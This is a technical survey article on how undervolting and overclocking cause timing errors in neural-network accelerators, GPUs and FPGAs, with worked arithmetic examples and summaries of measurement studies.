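# Timing errors in deep learning accelerators under reduced voltage and overclocking

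## Why low voltage or a fast clock produces wrong arithmetic

A deep learning accelerator is a chip, or a block within a chip, that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplication and addition. Graphics processors and more specialized designs, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), do this work. Like nearly all digital chips, an accelerator needs a supply voltage and a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed frequency and sets when circuits store their results. At a given clock frequency, the maker guarantees correct operation at a specific voltage, called the nominal voltage.

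Undervolting is running a chip below its nominal voltage at an unchanged clock frequency, and overclocking is running it above its rated frequency at an unchanged voltage. Taken far enough, either one causes timing errors, in which a circuit has not settled when the clock ticks and the chip stores a wrong value. Engineers undervolt to save energy and overclock to gain speed. Security researchers have done both to corrupt computations deliberately, and some have proposed using the resulting errors to protect neural networks against manipulated inputs. Timing errors can also occur unintentionally, when the voltage inside a busy data-center chip briefly drops.

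### Multiplying and adding in a grid

Each layer of a neural network combines a list of input numbers, called activations, with weights, which are numbers learned in training. Every output of the layer starts as a dot product, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. With weights 3, −4 and 2 and activations 2, 1 and 5, the products are 6, −4 and 10, and the running total goes from 6 to 2 to 12. At each step, a circuit called a multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit multiplies one weight by one activation and adds the product to the running total, which is called the partial sum until it is complete. An accumulator register holds the partial sum between steps.

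*ThUnderVolt* (Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018) used an accelerator modeled on the TPU, with 8-bit weights and activations and a 24-bit output, and several later studies use the same widths. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127, so no single product exceeds 16,384. A signed 24-bit number runs from −8,388,608 to 8,388,607. Even 256 products of the maximum size would add up to only about half of the largest positive value, and real totals are usually far smaller. The top bits of the accumulator therefore usually hold only copies of the sign bit.

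Designers arrange MAC units in a systolic array to multiply whole matrices. This is a grid in which each unit passes numbers to its neighbors on every clock cycle. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the weights are loaded first and stay in place. Activations then stream in from one side, each row starting one cycle after the row before. The first unit in a chain multiplies its weight by the first activation and passes the product to the second unit, which adds its own product one cycle later. Each later unit does the same, and the last one outputs the finished dot product. An N by N array multiplies a batch of B inputs by an N by N weight matrix in 2N + B cycles. With N and B both at 256, the array performs about 16.8 million multiply-accumulate operations in 768 cycles. The original TPU had a 256 by 256 grid, and Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* page lists the same size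 for the TPU v6e and TPU7x, and 128 by 128 for earlier cloud versions.

Other designs keep each partial sum in one place and move both the weights and the activations. In both arrangements, each step adds to the last stored total, so a wrong total stays wrong until the dot product is complete.

### The clock sets a deadline

Combinational logic, a network of gates with no memory, connects one register to the next. When the clock ticks, the first register outputs a new value, the change passes through the gates, and at the next tick the second register stores whatever value is at its input. The time between ticks, called the clock period, is one divided by the frequency, so at 500 MHz it is 2 nanoseconds.

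Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, a paper on attacking a phone through its own power controls, give the condition for a correct result. Leaving out a small constant, it is

T_clock ≥ T_register + T_path + T_setup

T_register is the time the first register needs to pass on its value, T_path is the delay of the slowest route through the gates, called the critical path, and T_setup is the short interval before the clock tick during which the input to the second register must already be steady. The slack is the clock period minus these three terms, and timing errors become possible once it is negative. The second register may then keep its old value, or it may store an intermediate value that appears while signals are still moving through the gates.

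Overclocking makes the left side of the inequality smaller. Undervolting makes the right side larger, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Either change, or a smaller amount of both, can cause the same failure. *VeSGA* (2026) demonstrates the combination on a classifier running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire). After the supply was lowered from 0.85 V to 0.65 V, every output still matched bit for bit at the original 187.5 MHz. When the clock was then raised at 0.65 V, the first errors appeared at 214 MHz, and only in the block that the design software's timing report had identified as critical.

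### What voltage does to delay and power

The relation between voltage and delay comes from how a gate works. To change its output, a gate must move a quantity of charge proportional to the supply voltage V, and the time this takes is that charge divided by the current its transistors can deliver. Older theory had the current grow with the square of V − Vth, where Vth is the threshold voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct. Sakurai and Newton (1990), in *Alpha-Power Law MOSFET Model and its Applications to CMOS Inverter Delay*, found that small transistors do not behave that way. Their measurements fitted a lower power, which they called alpha: 1.2 for one of the two transistor types in ordinary logic and 1.5 for the other, at a gate length of about one micrometer. Dividing charge by current gives the usual approximation, with a for alpha:

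delay ∝ V / (V − Vth)^a

The companion law covers dynamic power, the power that a chip spends on switching:

dynamic power ∝ V² × f

where f is the clock frequency. Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, set the two side by side in their survey of computing that tolerates errors. The square in the power law is what makes undervolting attractive, and the subtraction in the delay law is what limits it.

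Take a threshold of 0.35 V and an exponent of 1.3, plausible values for a chip with a nominal voltage of 0.9 V. Lowering the supply to 0.8 V multiplies dynamic power by (0.8/0.9)², or 0.79, a saving of about 21 percent. The delay formula gives 1.96 at 0.9 V and 2.26 at 0.8 V in arbitrary units, so the logic becomes about 15 percent slower. Further steps down cost more and more time:

| Supply voltage | Logic delay | Dynamic power at the same clock |
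| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 V | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 V | 115% | 79% |
| 0.7 V | 140% | 60% |
| 0.6 V | 186% | 44% |
| 0.5 V | 301% | 31% |

Suppose this chip runs at 500 MHz, a period of 2 ns, and the three terms on the right of the timing condition add up to 1.8 ns at 0.9 V. The slack is then 0.2 ns. At 0.8 V the same path takes about 2.08 ns, which is longer than the clock period. The lowest voltage that meets the condition is a little above 0.82 V. Raising the clock past 556 MHz at 0.9 V also breaks the condition, because the period drops below 1.8 ns. Overclocking by 11 percent finishes the work sooner but raises dynamic power by 11 percent, while undervolting reduces energy without changing the speed.

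The table's power figures leave out leakage, the power a chip loses to current that flows even when nothing switches. In the formula that Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) use for graphics processors in *Faults That Fortify*, leakage power falls only in direct proportion to voltage, so the saving on the whole chip at 0.8 V would be somewhat under 21 percent. The table's bottom rows are the least reliable, because Sakurai and Newton warn that their model describes transistors poorly near the threshold. Detailed simulation still supports the general pattern. Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, analyzed the layout of a systolic array for a 2-nanometer manufacturing process and found a top clock speed of 2.8 GHz at 0.9 V, 2.1 GHz at 0.7 V, 1.3 GHz at 0.5 V and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 V.

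### Why the errors land in the high-order bits

The high-order bits of a sum, which carry the largest values and the sign, tend to settle last, so timing errors are more likely to affect them. If the errors were spread evenly across all bits, many would hardly matter. An error in the lowest bit of a 24-bit total, for example, changes it by only 1.

Low voltage or a fast clock can produce wrong sums because carries take time to move through an adder. As in decimal addition on paper, a binary column that overflows sends a 1 to the next column. In the simplest adder, each column must wait for the carry from the column to its right, so the top bit of a 24-bit sum may depend on a signal that has passed through the 23 positions below it. Commercial adders shorten the wait by computing carries in groups, but the top bits still depend on the most inputs.

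Most additions need only short carries. The trouble comes when a total moves up from below zero. Chips store negative numbers in two's complement, a notation in which the top bit counts as negative (−8,388,608 in a 24-bit number) and all the others as positive. In this notation −1 is a row of 24 ones. Suppose that a partial sum stands at −1 and the next product is 1:

```
  partial sum (−1)               1111 1111 1111 1111 1111 1111
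  next product (+1)              0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0001
  correct sum (0)                0000 0000 0000 0000 0000 0000
  stored, if bits 0–16 settle    1111 1110 0000 0000 0000 0000
```

When a 24-bit adder adds 1 to −1, which is stored as 24 ones, the lowest column adds 1 and 1, giving 0 and a carry. Each higher column adds the carry from the column below to a 1 and a 0, which again gives 0 and a carry. If the clock ticks when the carry has passed through only bits 0 to 16, the seven bits above them still read 1, and the register stores −131,072 instead of 0. That error is eight times the largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers.

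A chip that is only slightly too slow can produce the largest errors. In this example, the error would have been larger if the carry had reached every bit except the last, because the register would have stored −8,388,608, the most negative number it can hold.

Gate-level simulations by Maras and colleagues closely match this picture. At every voltage they examined, the critical path ran through the accumulator's adder. When they assumed that all transistors had the same threshold voltage, the errors stayed almost entirely within the top seven of the 24 bits, as in the example. When they allowed for realistic variation in threshold voltage, errors began as low as the 12th bit. Cutting the inputs from 8 bits to 4 barely changed the chance of an error, because the unstable signals arise in the 24-bit adder regardless of input width. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same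 pattern in a 22-nanometer design with a nominal voltage of 0.9 V. Large errors were frequent in the upper bits, while errors in the lower bits stayed within the range of ordinary values.

Researchers disagree about how often long carries occur. Zhang, Ghodsi and colleagues assume that digital circuits rarely use their slowest paths, which would make errors occasional. Maras and colleagues argue that systolic arrays are different because every unit repeats the same operation, and that a unit with slow transistors will keep failing. In *READ* (2023), Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that the timing error rate (the share of operations that suffer a timing error) rose and fell with the rate at which partial sums changed sign, across different network layers and array designs. This helps reconcile the two views, because it means that an error needs both a slow circuit and a pair of numbers that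 produces a long carry. Such pairs are common, since weights can be positive or negative and partial sums near zero therefore change sign often.

Even a low timing error rate can affect many outputs, because each output needs many operations. If each operation fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of an output's N operations fails is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At an error rate of 0.01 percent and 1,000 operations per output, close to one output in ten is affected.

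All this applies to integer accumulators. Omidi and colleagues tested floating-point numbers, which store a value as a string of digits (the mantissa) and a separate scale (the exponent). They repeated a multiplication a billion times on an undervolted Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, and nearly all of the flipped bits fell in the mantissa, where they changed the result only slightly. The test covered only multiplication at the lowest voltage at which the card remained stable, so it provides little evidence about long sums or harsher undervolting. It is still a reason not to assume that the seven-bit pattern holds on every chip.

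### The margin that makers leave

Manufacturing leaves some transistors slower than others, even in chips of the same model, and heat and age change their speed. The voltage that reaches the circuits also dips briefly when the current drawn changes suddenly (a voltage droop). Makers therefore set the nominal voltage higher than a typical chip needs, and the extra is called the guardband. The lowest voltage at which a given program still runs correctly on a given chip at a given frequency is its Vmin. In the 500 MHz example, Vmin is a little above 0.82 V and the guardband is about 0.08 V. The FPGA in *VeSGA* had a guardband of at least 0.2 V at its original clock speed. Its Vmin may have been below 0.65 V, the lowest voltage the board's regulator could supply.

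Below Vmin, errors tend to increase quickly. Omidi and colleagues describe the probability of a fault as growing exponentially as the voltage margin shrinks, with a sharp transition from reliable operation to frequent errors. Their formula reaches a probability of 1 at Vmin itself, so it is more useful for showing how steep the rise is than for calculating error rates. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues point to one cause, which is that engineers consider slack wasteful and remove as much of it as they can. Many paths then end up nearly as slow as the critical one, and a small further drop in voltage makes many of them too slow for the clock period.

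Most modern chips already change their voltage while they run, without causing errors. They use dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), a control system through which software adjusts voltage and clock frequency to the workload. In the example, a DVFS controller that lowered the voltage to 0.8 V would also slow the clock to about 433 MHz. Dynamic power would fall by about 32 percent, but the energy for each operation would fall by only 21 percent, because the work would take longer. The controller picks from a list of voltage and frequency pairs that the manufacturer chose to be safe. Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Not Trust Power Management* that the real limits shift with temperature, ageing and manufacturing, and that operators cannot practically measure them for every device. On some processors, privileged software can also set voltage and frequency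 separately by writing to special control registers. This helps anyone exploring the guardband, but it also lets an attacker who controls the operating system combine a high clock frequency with a low voltage.

### Memory fails in a different way

Low voltage also corrupts stored data, through a separate mechanism. On-chip memory (SRAM) usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors that keep one another in a stable state. Lowering the voltage makes that state less stable, so electrical noise or the act of reading can flip the bit. This can happen without a missed deadline, so slowing the clock may not prevent it, and a flipped weight stays wrong until something overwrites it. But stored data are easier to protect than calculations. An error-correcting code adds a few check bits when the chip writes a value and uses them to find and repair a flip when the chip reads it back. A newly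 calculated sum has no such check bits. *VolTune* (2026), a paper on voltage control for FPGAs, cites experiments in which the built-in code of FPGA memories corrected over 90 percent of the faults that undervolting caused. Designers can also give the memory a separate, higher voltage, as Maras and colleagues did in their simulations. For these reasons, much of the research on accelerators, including *CREATE* and *READ*, assumes that the memory is sound and looks only at errors in the logic.

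### Catching errors or letting them pass

A timing error in the circuits that control a program may crash it. An error in a MAC unit causes no such crash, because a wrong value such as −131,072 is still a valid partial sum, and the next unit adds its product to it as usual. A wrong result delivered without a crash or warning is called silent data corruption. In *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing*, Sakib, Safarpour and colleagues (2026) simulated a wireless receiver at falling voltages and used a checksum to detect wrong results. The checksum caught nearly all the corrupted outputs at voltages below the one where errors first appeared, but it missed some around that voltage.

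Designers who accept that timing errors will happen can use error detection or error propagation. Error detection catches and repairs each error, for instance with Razor flip-flops, registers that sample a signal a second time slightly later and compare the two samples. Error propagation lets the wrong value pass into the result and relies on the network to tolerate it. Detection keeps the arithmetic right, but it needs extra circuitry (about 30 percent more area in earlier systolic arrays with Razor, according to Sakib and colleagues) and, in its basic form, time to redo the failed step. Propagation needs no extra hardware or time, but it depends on errors being rare or small, and undervolted accumulators tend to make large ones.

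## Graphics cards run below their rated voltage

Makers do not publish the guardband of a graphics card, so researchers have measured it by lowering the voltage until programs fail. Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues did this in *Safe Limits on Voltage Reduction Efficiency in GPUs* (2015) with four Nvidia models, the GTX 480, 580, 680 and 780. These cards, released between 2010 and 2013, are obsolete and lack the dedicated matrix-multiplication units in Nvidia's current data-center chips. The study is still useful because it recorded how far the voltage could fall before each program failed, and what kind of failure followed.

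### Finding Vmin

The 57 test programs were written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general computations on graphics cards. They included matrix multiplication, sorting, option pricing and physical simulation. Leng and colleagues used an overclocking tool to lower the processor's voltage in steps of 12 millivolts (mV), without changing its clock speed or the card's memory settings. They adjusted the fan so that every program started at 40 °C. A program's Vmin was the lowest voltage at which it gave a correct output 1,000 times in a row. This test can miss rare errors, since a program that fails once in 400 runs still has about an 8 percent chance of passing.

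On the GTX 680, which has a nominal voltage of 1.09 V at 1.1 GHz, Vmin ranged from 0.89 V to 0.99 V, with most programs near 0.93 V. The other cards had similar margins:

| Card | Manufacturing process | Smallest margin below nominal | Largest margin below nominal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTX 480 | 40 nm | 11.5% | 23.3% |
| GTX 580 | 40 nm | 11.6% | 20.3% |
| GTX 680 | 28 nm | 9.2% | 18.3% |
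| GTX 780 | 28 nm | 14.0% | 22.5% |

Running each program at its own Vmin cut the energy use of the whole GTX 680 card by 14 to 25 percent, with an average of 21 percent. On the GTX 480, the savings were 8 to 22 percent. The largest saving on the GTX 680, 25 percent, came from a Monte Carlo simulation with a Vmin of 0.94 V. Dynamic power scales with V², so the processor should use about 26 percent less at that voltage. An image-filtering program with a Vmin of 0.99 V saved 14 percent, compared with about 17.5 percent by the same calculation. Part of the gap comes from the card's memory chips, because undervolting the processor does not reduce the power they draw.

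### Why some programs need more voltage

A spread of 0.1 V between programs on one card is surprising, since they all use the same transistors at the same clock speed. Leng and colleagues looked for the cause by ruling out candidates. They compared five GTX 780 cards and found that Vmin for the same program differed by up to 0.07 V from card to card. Heating a card from 40 °C to 70 °C raised Vmin by about 0.02 V. But both effects moved all the programs up or down by roughly the same amount, so neither could explain why one program needed more voltage than another. Ageing was also an unlikely cause, because the experiments took only a few months. That left variation in the voltage that reached the circuits:

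V_actual = V_supply − I × R − L × dI/dt

I is the current, R and L are the resistance and inductance of the path that delivers it, and dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes. If the I × R term had dominated, the programs that drew the most power would have needed the highest voltage, but the measurements showed no such relation. The paper concluded that the L × dI/dt term mattered most, meaning that sudden rises in current were causing voltage droops.

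They then narrowed down when the droops happened. Functions that copied data to and from the card worked at 0.89 V, so copying did not cause the droops. A kernel is a function that the card executes across many threads at once. Lowering the voltage only while a single kernel ran gave almost the same Vmin as lowering it for the whole program. Starting the kernel's threads in stages made no difference. The remaining explanation was that droops happen when cores that stalled during a kernel, often while waiting for data from memory, resume work together. The two programs with the highest Vmin were both limited by memory speed.

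Leng and colleagues did not measure the voltage inside the chip, so they inferred that droops were the cause by ruling out other explanations. Later work gives this inference some support. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020), a survey that shares two authors with the 2015 study, reports that a simulator of voltage noise in graphics processors had a correlation of 0.9 with measured Vmin. It also describes a 32-core server processor whose built-in oscilloscope showed the largest droops when every pair of cores was active. With all cores busy, Vmin was almost the same for all 25 test programs. Vmin therefore does not depend on the program in every chip, since droops that are large under any heavy load can hide the differences between programs.

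Where Vmin does depend on the program, software may be able to predict it. The 2015 study trained a small neural network on 28 hardware counters, which record activity such as cache misses and instructions completed per cycle. On the kernels used to build it, the network never overestimated the safe voltage reduction by more than 3 percent of nominal voltage. With another 3 percent added for safety, using the predictions saved an average of 16.9 percent of energy, out of a possible 21 percent.

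*Predictive Guardbanding* (Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a design for a complete system. Software would set the voltage for each kernel, and sensors on the chip would detect unexpectedly deep droops. If one occurred, the system would stop the kernel and run it again at nominal voltage. The paper estimated that this would cut the monthly cost of a server with four graphics cards from $731 to $705. The estimate was based on the Tesla K80, a data-center card, and assumed that it would behave like the GTX 680.

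### Silent corruption or a crash

Leng and colleagues ran each program 100 times at every voltage step to see how it failed below Vmin. Of the programs, 37 failed mainly through silent data corruption. The other 20 mostly crashed, with an error message or an illegal memory access. The image-filtering program was among the 37. At 11.3 percent below nominal voltage, 63 of its runs were correct, 36 finished normally with wrong output, and one reported an error.

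Lowering the voltage by another 4 to 5 percent of nominal, about 0.05 V on the GTX 680, usually crashed the operating system. Errors could become frequent well before that. One physics simulation failed in 3 percent of runs at 10 percent below nominal and in 90 percent of runs at 12 percent below, a difference of only about 22 mV. Like Stanley-Marbell and colleagues, the authors suggest that the cause is designers leaving many paths with almost no slack. They also decided the small extra saving below Vmin was not worth the trouble of detecting the errors.

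The clearest difference between the two groups' source code was in the loops. Programs that tended to crash had many conditional branches and function calls inside their loops, while programs that tended to corrupt their output silently had few and repeated their loops a fixed number of times. A wrong number can do more damage in a program with many branches and calls, because it may determine which instruction runs next or which memory address the program reads. A bad address can point outside the program's memory and crash it. In a fixed loop with few branches, the wrong number usually just enters the next calculation.

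By this reasoning, matrix multiplication should mostly fail silently, because the matrix sizes fix the number of steps and the matrix values don't affect which addresses the program reads. This is a prediction from Leng and colleagues' results, since matrix multiplication was not among the six programs for which they published detailed failure counts. It also covers only arithmetic errors. The circuits that schedule instructions and calculate addresses run at the same low voltage, and errors there can still cause a crash. In the *VeSGA* experiment, the classifier hung on one dataset at 230 MHz, only 16 MHz above the frequency at which it first gave wrong outputs, and on every dataset at 250 MHz and above.

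The 2015 study could not detect small errors in floating-point programs, because it counted their results as correct if they were within 0.01 percent of the reference run. Integer results had to match exactly. A number in single precision, the common 32-bit format, has 23 stored mantissa bits, and flipping any one of the lowest ten changes the value by less than 0.01 percent. Some of these programs may therefore have made small errors above their reported Vmin. The mantissa flips that Omidi and colleagues saw on an RTX 3090 make that plausible. Errors of this size would rarely matter for a neural network, since rounding a number to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can already change it by up to about 0.4 percent.

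### Neural networks on AMD cards

The 2019 paper added one neural network, the image classifier AlexNet, to the test programs but did not report a separate Vmin for it. In *Decoupling GPGPU voltage-frequency scaling for deep-learning applications*, Mendes, Tomás and Roma (2022) studied neural networks in much more detail on two AMD cards, the Vega 10 Frontier Edition and the Radeon 5700 XT. They chose AMD because Nvidia offered little software for setting voltage and frequency independently.

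The first tests used small programs that each stressed one part of the chip. At high clock speeds, a program made of multiply-accumulate operations gave wrong results over a range of voltages before the card crashed. A program that stressed the level-2 cache, an on-chip memory that the cores share, either worked correctly or crashed the card. At lower clock speeds (below 1,440 MHz on the Vega 10 and 1,600 MHz on the Radeon), both cards worked correctly even at the lowest voltage setting.

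In matrix multiplication, the arithmetic units limited how far the voltage could fall when the matrices were small, while traffic between the cache and the main memory limited it when they were large. The card tolerated less undervolting with large matrices, so a large multiplication may crash it at a voltage where a small one would still run.

Mendes and colleagues also checked individual network layers for errors on the Vega 10, at the lowest voltages that did not crash it. They counted any difference of 0.001 percent or more as an error, a limit ten times stricter than the Nvidia study's. They could not require an exact match, because the software sometimes changed the order of operations, which altered results slightly even at nominal voltage. In fully connected layers, which consist of a matrix multiplication, 98 percent of the results were accurate. The relative error in the other 2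 percent was as low as 0.14 percent, which would still count as silent corruption in the Nvidia study.

The inputs may have made these errors look milder than they would be in practice. All the floating-point inputs were between 0.1 and 1, so the sums only grew. Real weights can be negative, in which case positive and negative products partly cancel. The total is then smaller, so an error of the same absolute size is larger relative to it.

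The layer tests covered both training and inference, which is the use of a network after training. In convolution layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, the crash voltages for training and inference differed by only about 10 mV, although inference produced errors over a wider range of voltages. Convolutions failed at higher voltages than the single-component tests did. According to the paper, this is due to voltage droops as different parts of the chip switch on and off, which is consistent with the findings on Nvidia cards.

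They then trained four complete image classifiers at reduced voltage. At 150 mV below the default, final accuracy differed from normal training by −0.24 to +0.28 percentage points. This is good evidence that those networks could train normally at that voltage. It is weaker evidence of how many errors training can tolerate, because the paper gives no count of the errors in these runs.

Compared with the card's fastest default setting, undervolting at the highest clock speed cut the energy for training by 20 to 24 percent. Lowering the clock as well raised the saving to 33 to 38 percent, with little change in training time. But one of AMD's own slower settings, 1,270 MHz at 1.0 V, used about the same energy as the best undervolted settings. Compared with that setting, undervolting made training up to 10 percent faster.

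Mendes and colleagues conclude that users can safely undervolt these cards by 15 to 25 percent. By "safely" they mean without much loss of accuracy, which is a looser standard than Vmin because it allows some wrong results. The safe range depends on cooling, because the cards tolerated less undervolting above about 70 to 75 °C. The Nvidia tests stopped at 70 °C.

### Little data on current accelerators

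Nvidia, AMD and Google publish no Vmin or guardband figures for their 2025 and 2026 data-center accelerators. The older margins may not apply to these chips, because they have different circuits, lower nominal voltages and more active power management.

Research on chip design gives a rough idea of the margins engineers plan for. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) assumes that a conventional design at a nominal 0.8 V allows 15 percent extra delay for ageing and 5 percent for random variation. With the delay formula and example values from the previous section, this total of 20 percent corresponds to a voltage drop of about 0.1 V, or 12 percent. These margins are assumptions used to compare design methods, not measurements of a product, and they don't allow for voltage droops.

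Graphics cards may now use some of their voltage margin to run faster. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) tested ten graphics processors, including Nvidia's H100 NVL, and found that most ran 5 to 16 percent above their specified boost clock. Nvidia's cards raise their clock speed automatically when temperature and power allow, and the specified boost clock is only a guaranteed minimum. The remaining guardband can't be determined from these speeds without the matching voltages.

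Current workloads may also need more voltage margin. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) reports that running language models causes large swings in power. Differences between chips matter too, especially in large fleets. Meta (2025) puts silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices and notes that they depend on voltage, frequency and temperature. A test of five cards, like the one on the GTX 780, would probably miss a fault that rare.

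## Programmable chips pushed past their voltage and clock limits

The graphics-card tests compared finished outputs, so they showed when a program failed but little about which bits were wrong. Researchers can study the errors more closely on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, because many FPGA boards let them set the voltage and clock freely and read back every bit of the output.

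### A small array at rising clock speeds

Chamberlin, Gerber and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Timing Error Characteristics from Overclocked Systolic Multiply–Accumulate Arrays in FPGAs*, built a systolic array of four MAC units, two by two, and overclocked it at nominal voltage. They had the design software produce a circuit that would work at 125 MHz, then raised the clock from 125 to 450 MHz in steps of 5 MHz. At each step the array did the same multiplication 4,000 times:

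```
   7  11       5  53       222   580
  13  23   ×  17  19   =   456  1126
```

Each output is the sum of two products. With 8-bit inputs, this sum can require 17 bits, so each output has 131,071 possible wrong values.

All four outputs were correct up to 310 MHz. At 315 MHz, about 2.5 times the design speed, one bit of the top-right output was wrong. At 420 MHz, 12 to 14 of the 68 output bits were wrong.

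The errors started at a much higher clock speed than the design software had predicted. In Chamberlin's (2024) master's thesis, the software predicted that the slowest path in the circuit could fail at 135 MHz, and that the slowest path to the output bit that failed first in testing could fail at 168 MHz. The software assumes the highest allowed temperature and the lowest allowed voltage, but the board ran at about 46 °C and at nominal voltage. Much of the gap is therefore a guardband in clock speed rather than voltage.

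A faster clock did not always produce more errors. The top-right output was wrong in some or all runs at every step from 315 to 365 MHz, correct in every run from 370 to 395 MHz, and wrong again from 400 MHz. A likely reason is that an output bit can change several times before it settles, so an earlier clock edge may sample it while it happens to have the right value. If so, a circuit that passes a test at one speed could still fail at a slightly lower one.

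### Why the same errors repeat

Over thousands of runs, most outputs took only one or two distinct wrong values at any one frequency. The largest number was seven, for the bottom-right output at 400 MHz.

Timing errors repeat because mostly the same signals are late in each run. If the array starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, the same gates switch in the same order, with nearly the same delays, so the clock edge captures the same unfinished result. Small fluctuations in voltage, temperature or the clock itself matter only for signals that change very close to the edge.

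The thesis's later tests, with 110 runs at each frequency, fit this explanation. In a multiplication of prime numbers, bit 7 (counting from bit 0, the lowest) was always correct at 320 MHz. It was wrong in 20 percent of outputs at 325 MHz and in 25 percent from 330 to 365 MHz. With four outputs per run, a steady 25 percent suggests that the same output failed every time. The change from never failing to always failing took an increase of 10 MHz, which shortens the clock period by less than 0.1 nanoseconds.

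Neighboring frequencies often gave exactly the same wrong values. At certain frequencies the results became unstable and new values appeared. A few megahertz higher the results settled again, often on those new values. This is consistent with another signal starting to miss the deadline at each unstable point.

The errors also depended heavily on the inputs. Chamberlin tested four kinds of matrices:

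| Kind of input | Example from the thesis | First error | Wrong bits at 400 MHz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity matrix | (1 0; 0 1) × (3 3; 7 7) | 415 MHz | 0 |
| Diagonal matrix | (3 0; 0 7) × (3 3; 7 7) | 395 MHz | 1 |
| Factors that differ in a fixed number of bits | (1 1; 7 7) × (3 3; 7 7) | 390 MHz | 1 |
| Prime numbers | (23 23; 31 31) × (3 3; 7 7) | 325 MHz | 7 |

Higher bits generally failed at lower frequencies than lower bits did. Bits 0 to 2 and all bits above bit 8 never failed. The correct results in the thesis's examples are all positive and no larger than 310, so the bits above bit 8 should have stayed at zero. The tests therefore left out the case that causes the largest errors, in which a partial sum crosses zero and a carry has to travel to the top of the accumulator. Even so, an error in bit 7 changes a result by 128, which is large compared with the correct results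 of 230 and 310.

### What this does to the random-bit-flip assumption

Chamberlin and colleagues point out that real timing errors are far from random. Many studies of faulty hardware, however, flip bits at random in a simulated network and measure how much accuracy it loses, without ever running a chip outside its limits.

In their own data, about a fifth of the output bits were wrong at 420 MHz. Over 4,000 runs, each of the four outputs took between one and three different wrong values, but would have taken well over a thousand if each bit had flipped independently at that rate.

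Running a calculation twice and comparing the answers is a common safeguard that catches most random faults, but a repeatable timing error may give the same wrong answer both times. The second run would need a slower clock, a higher voltage or a different circuit to catch such an error. Repeatable errors might also be predictable, and Chamberlin and colleagues hope that designers will learn to anticipate specific wrong values and correct them.

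The error that comes from assuming random faults when estimating a network's accuracy is clearer for memory than for arithmetic. In *MoRS*, Yüksel, Salami and colleagues (2021) used maps of faults caused by undervolting FPGA memory blocks. The faults clustered and appeared in mostly the same places from run to run. On one board at its lowest working voltage, only about 10 percent of the memory blocks had any faults. The researchers then placed network weights in simulated memory and compared the effects of the real fault pattern with those of randomly scattered faults at the same overall rate. The random version missed the true classification accuracy by up to 23.2 percent, compared with up to 6.2 percent for a model that imitated the real pattern. Memory and arithmetic fail in different ways, so these figures don't apply directly to arithmetic, but they are a reason to distrust accuracy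 estimates based on random bit flips.

The array experiment also supports only limited conclusions. It used a single board, and Chamberlin and colleagues expect other boards to behave differently. It did not run a neural network, and each output added up only two products, whereas a layer in a real network may add up hundreds. The design avoided the FPGA's dedicated multiplier blocks, which practical accelerators normally use.

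The main limit on the repeatability result is that software reset the array between calculations. In a working accelerator, each unit still holds values from the previous step, and these affect which signals have to change. The same weight and activation could therefore give a correct result after one step and a wrong one after another. Repeating a whole layer from the same starting point should still reproduce most of the errors, but the experiment did not test this.

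In *Safe Overclocking for CNN Accelerators through Algorithm-Level Error Detection*, Marty, Yuki and Derrien (2020) added an error check to a complete FPGA accelerator for image networks and overclocked it, raising its throughput by up to 60 percent.

### Image classifiers on three identical boards

Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, ran complete neural networks at reduced voltage on three boards of the same model, each with a 16-nanometer FPGA that had a nominal voltage of 0.85 V. They used an accelerator design from Xilinx, the chip's maker, to run five image classifiers at 333 MHz with 8-bit weights. The memory blocks had a separate supply, but the team concentrated on the logic supply because it accounted for more than 99.9 percent of the on-chip power.

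The classifiers kept their full accuracy down to an average of 0.57 V. The guardband was therefore 0.28 V, or 33 percent of the nominal voltage, wider than on any of the Nvidia cards. The two results are not quite comparable, because Salami and colleagues checked for a loss of accuracy, whereas the researchers who tested the Nvidia cards checked for wrong outputs. Some arithmetic errors may have begun above 0.57 V without changing the networks' answers.

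An FPGA also needs a wide margin because, as *VolTune* explains, its safe voltage depends partly on temperature, voltage droops and the timing of the user's circuit, none of which is known precisely at design time. A circuit that runs well below its top speed has even more margin.

At 0.57 V, the accelerator did 2.6 times as many operations per watt as at nominal voltage, with no loss of speed or accuracy. The V² law for dynamic power predicts only a 2.2-fold gain. Leakage may account for the difference, since it can fall faster than in direct proportion to voltage.

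Below 0.57 V, accuracy fell quickly. At about 0.54 V the classifiers did no better than chance, and at any lower voltage the chip stopped responding. Efficiency rose by another 43 percent between 0.57 V and 0.54 V, but the gain is not useful if the outputs are random. It is also hard to explain by the lower voltage alone, because the V² law predicts a gain of about 11 percent.

The usable range below Vmin was also about as small as the variation between boards. Across the three boards, Vmin varied by 31 millivolts (mV) and the crash voltage by 18 mV. A setting that is safe on one board may therefore cause errors on another of the same model. Older FPGAs show similar variation in their memory blocks. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that one of two identical boards had 254 faults per megabit at its crash voltage and the other had 60.

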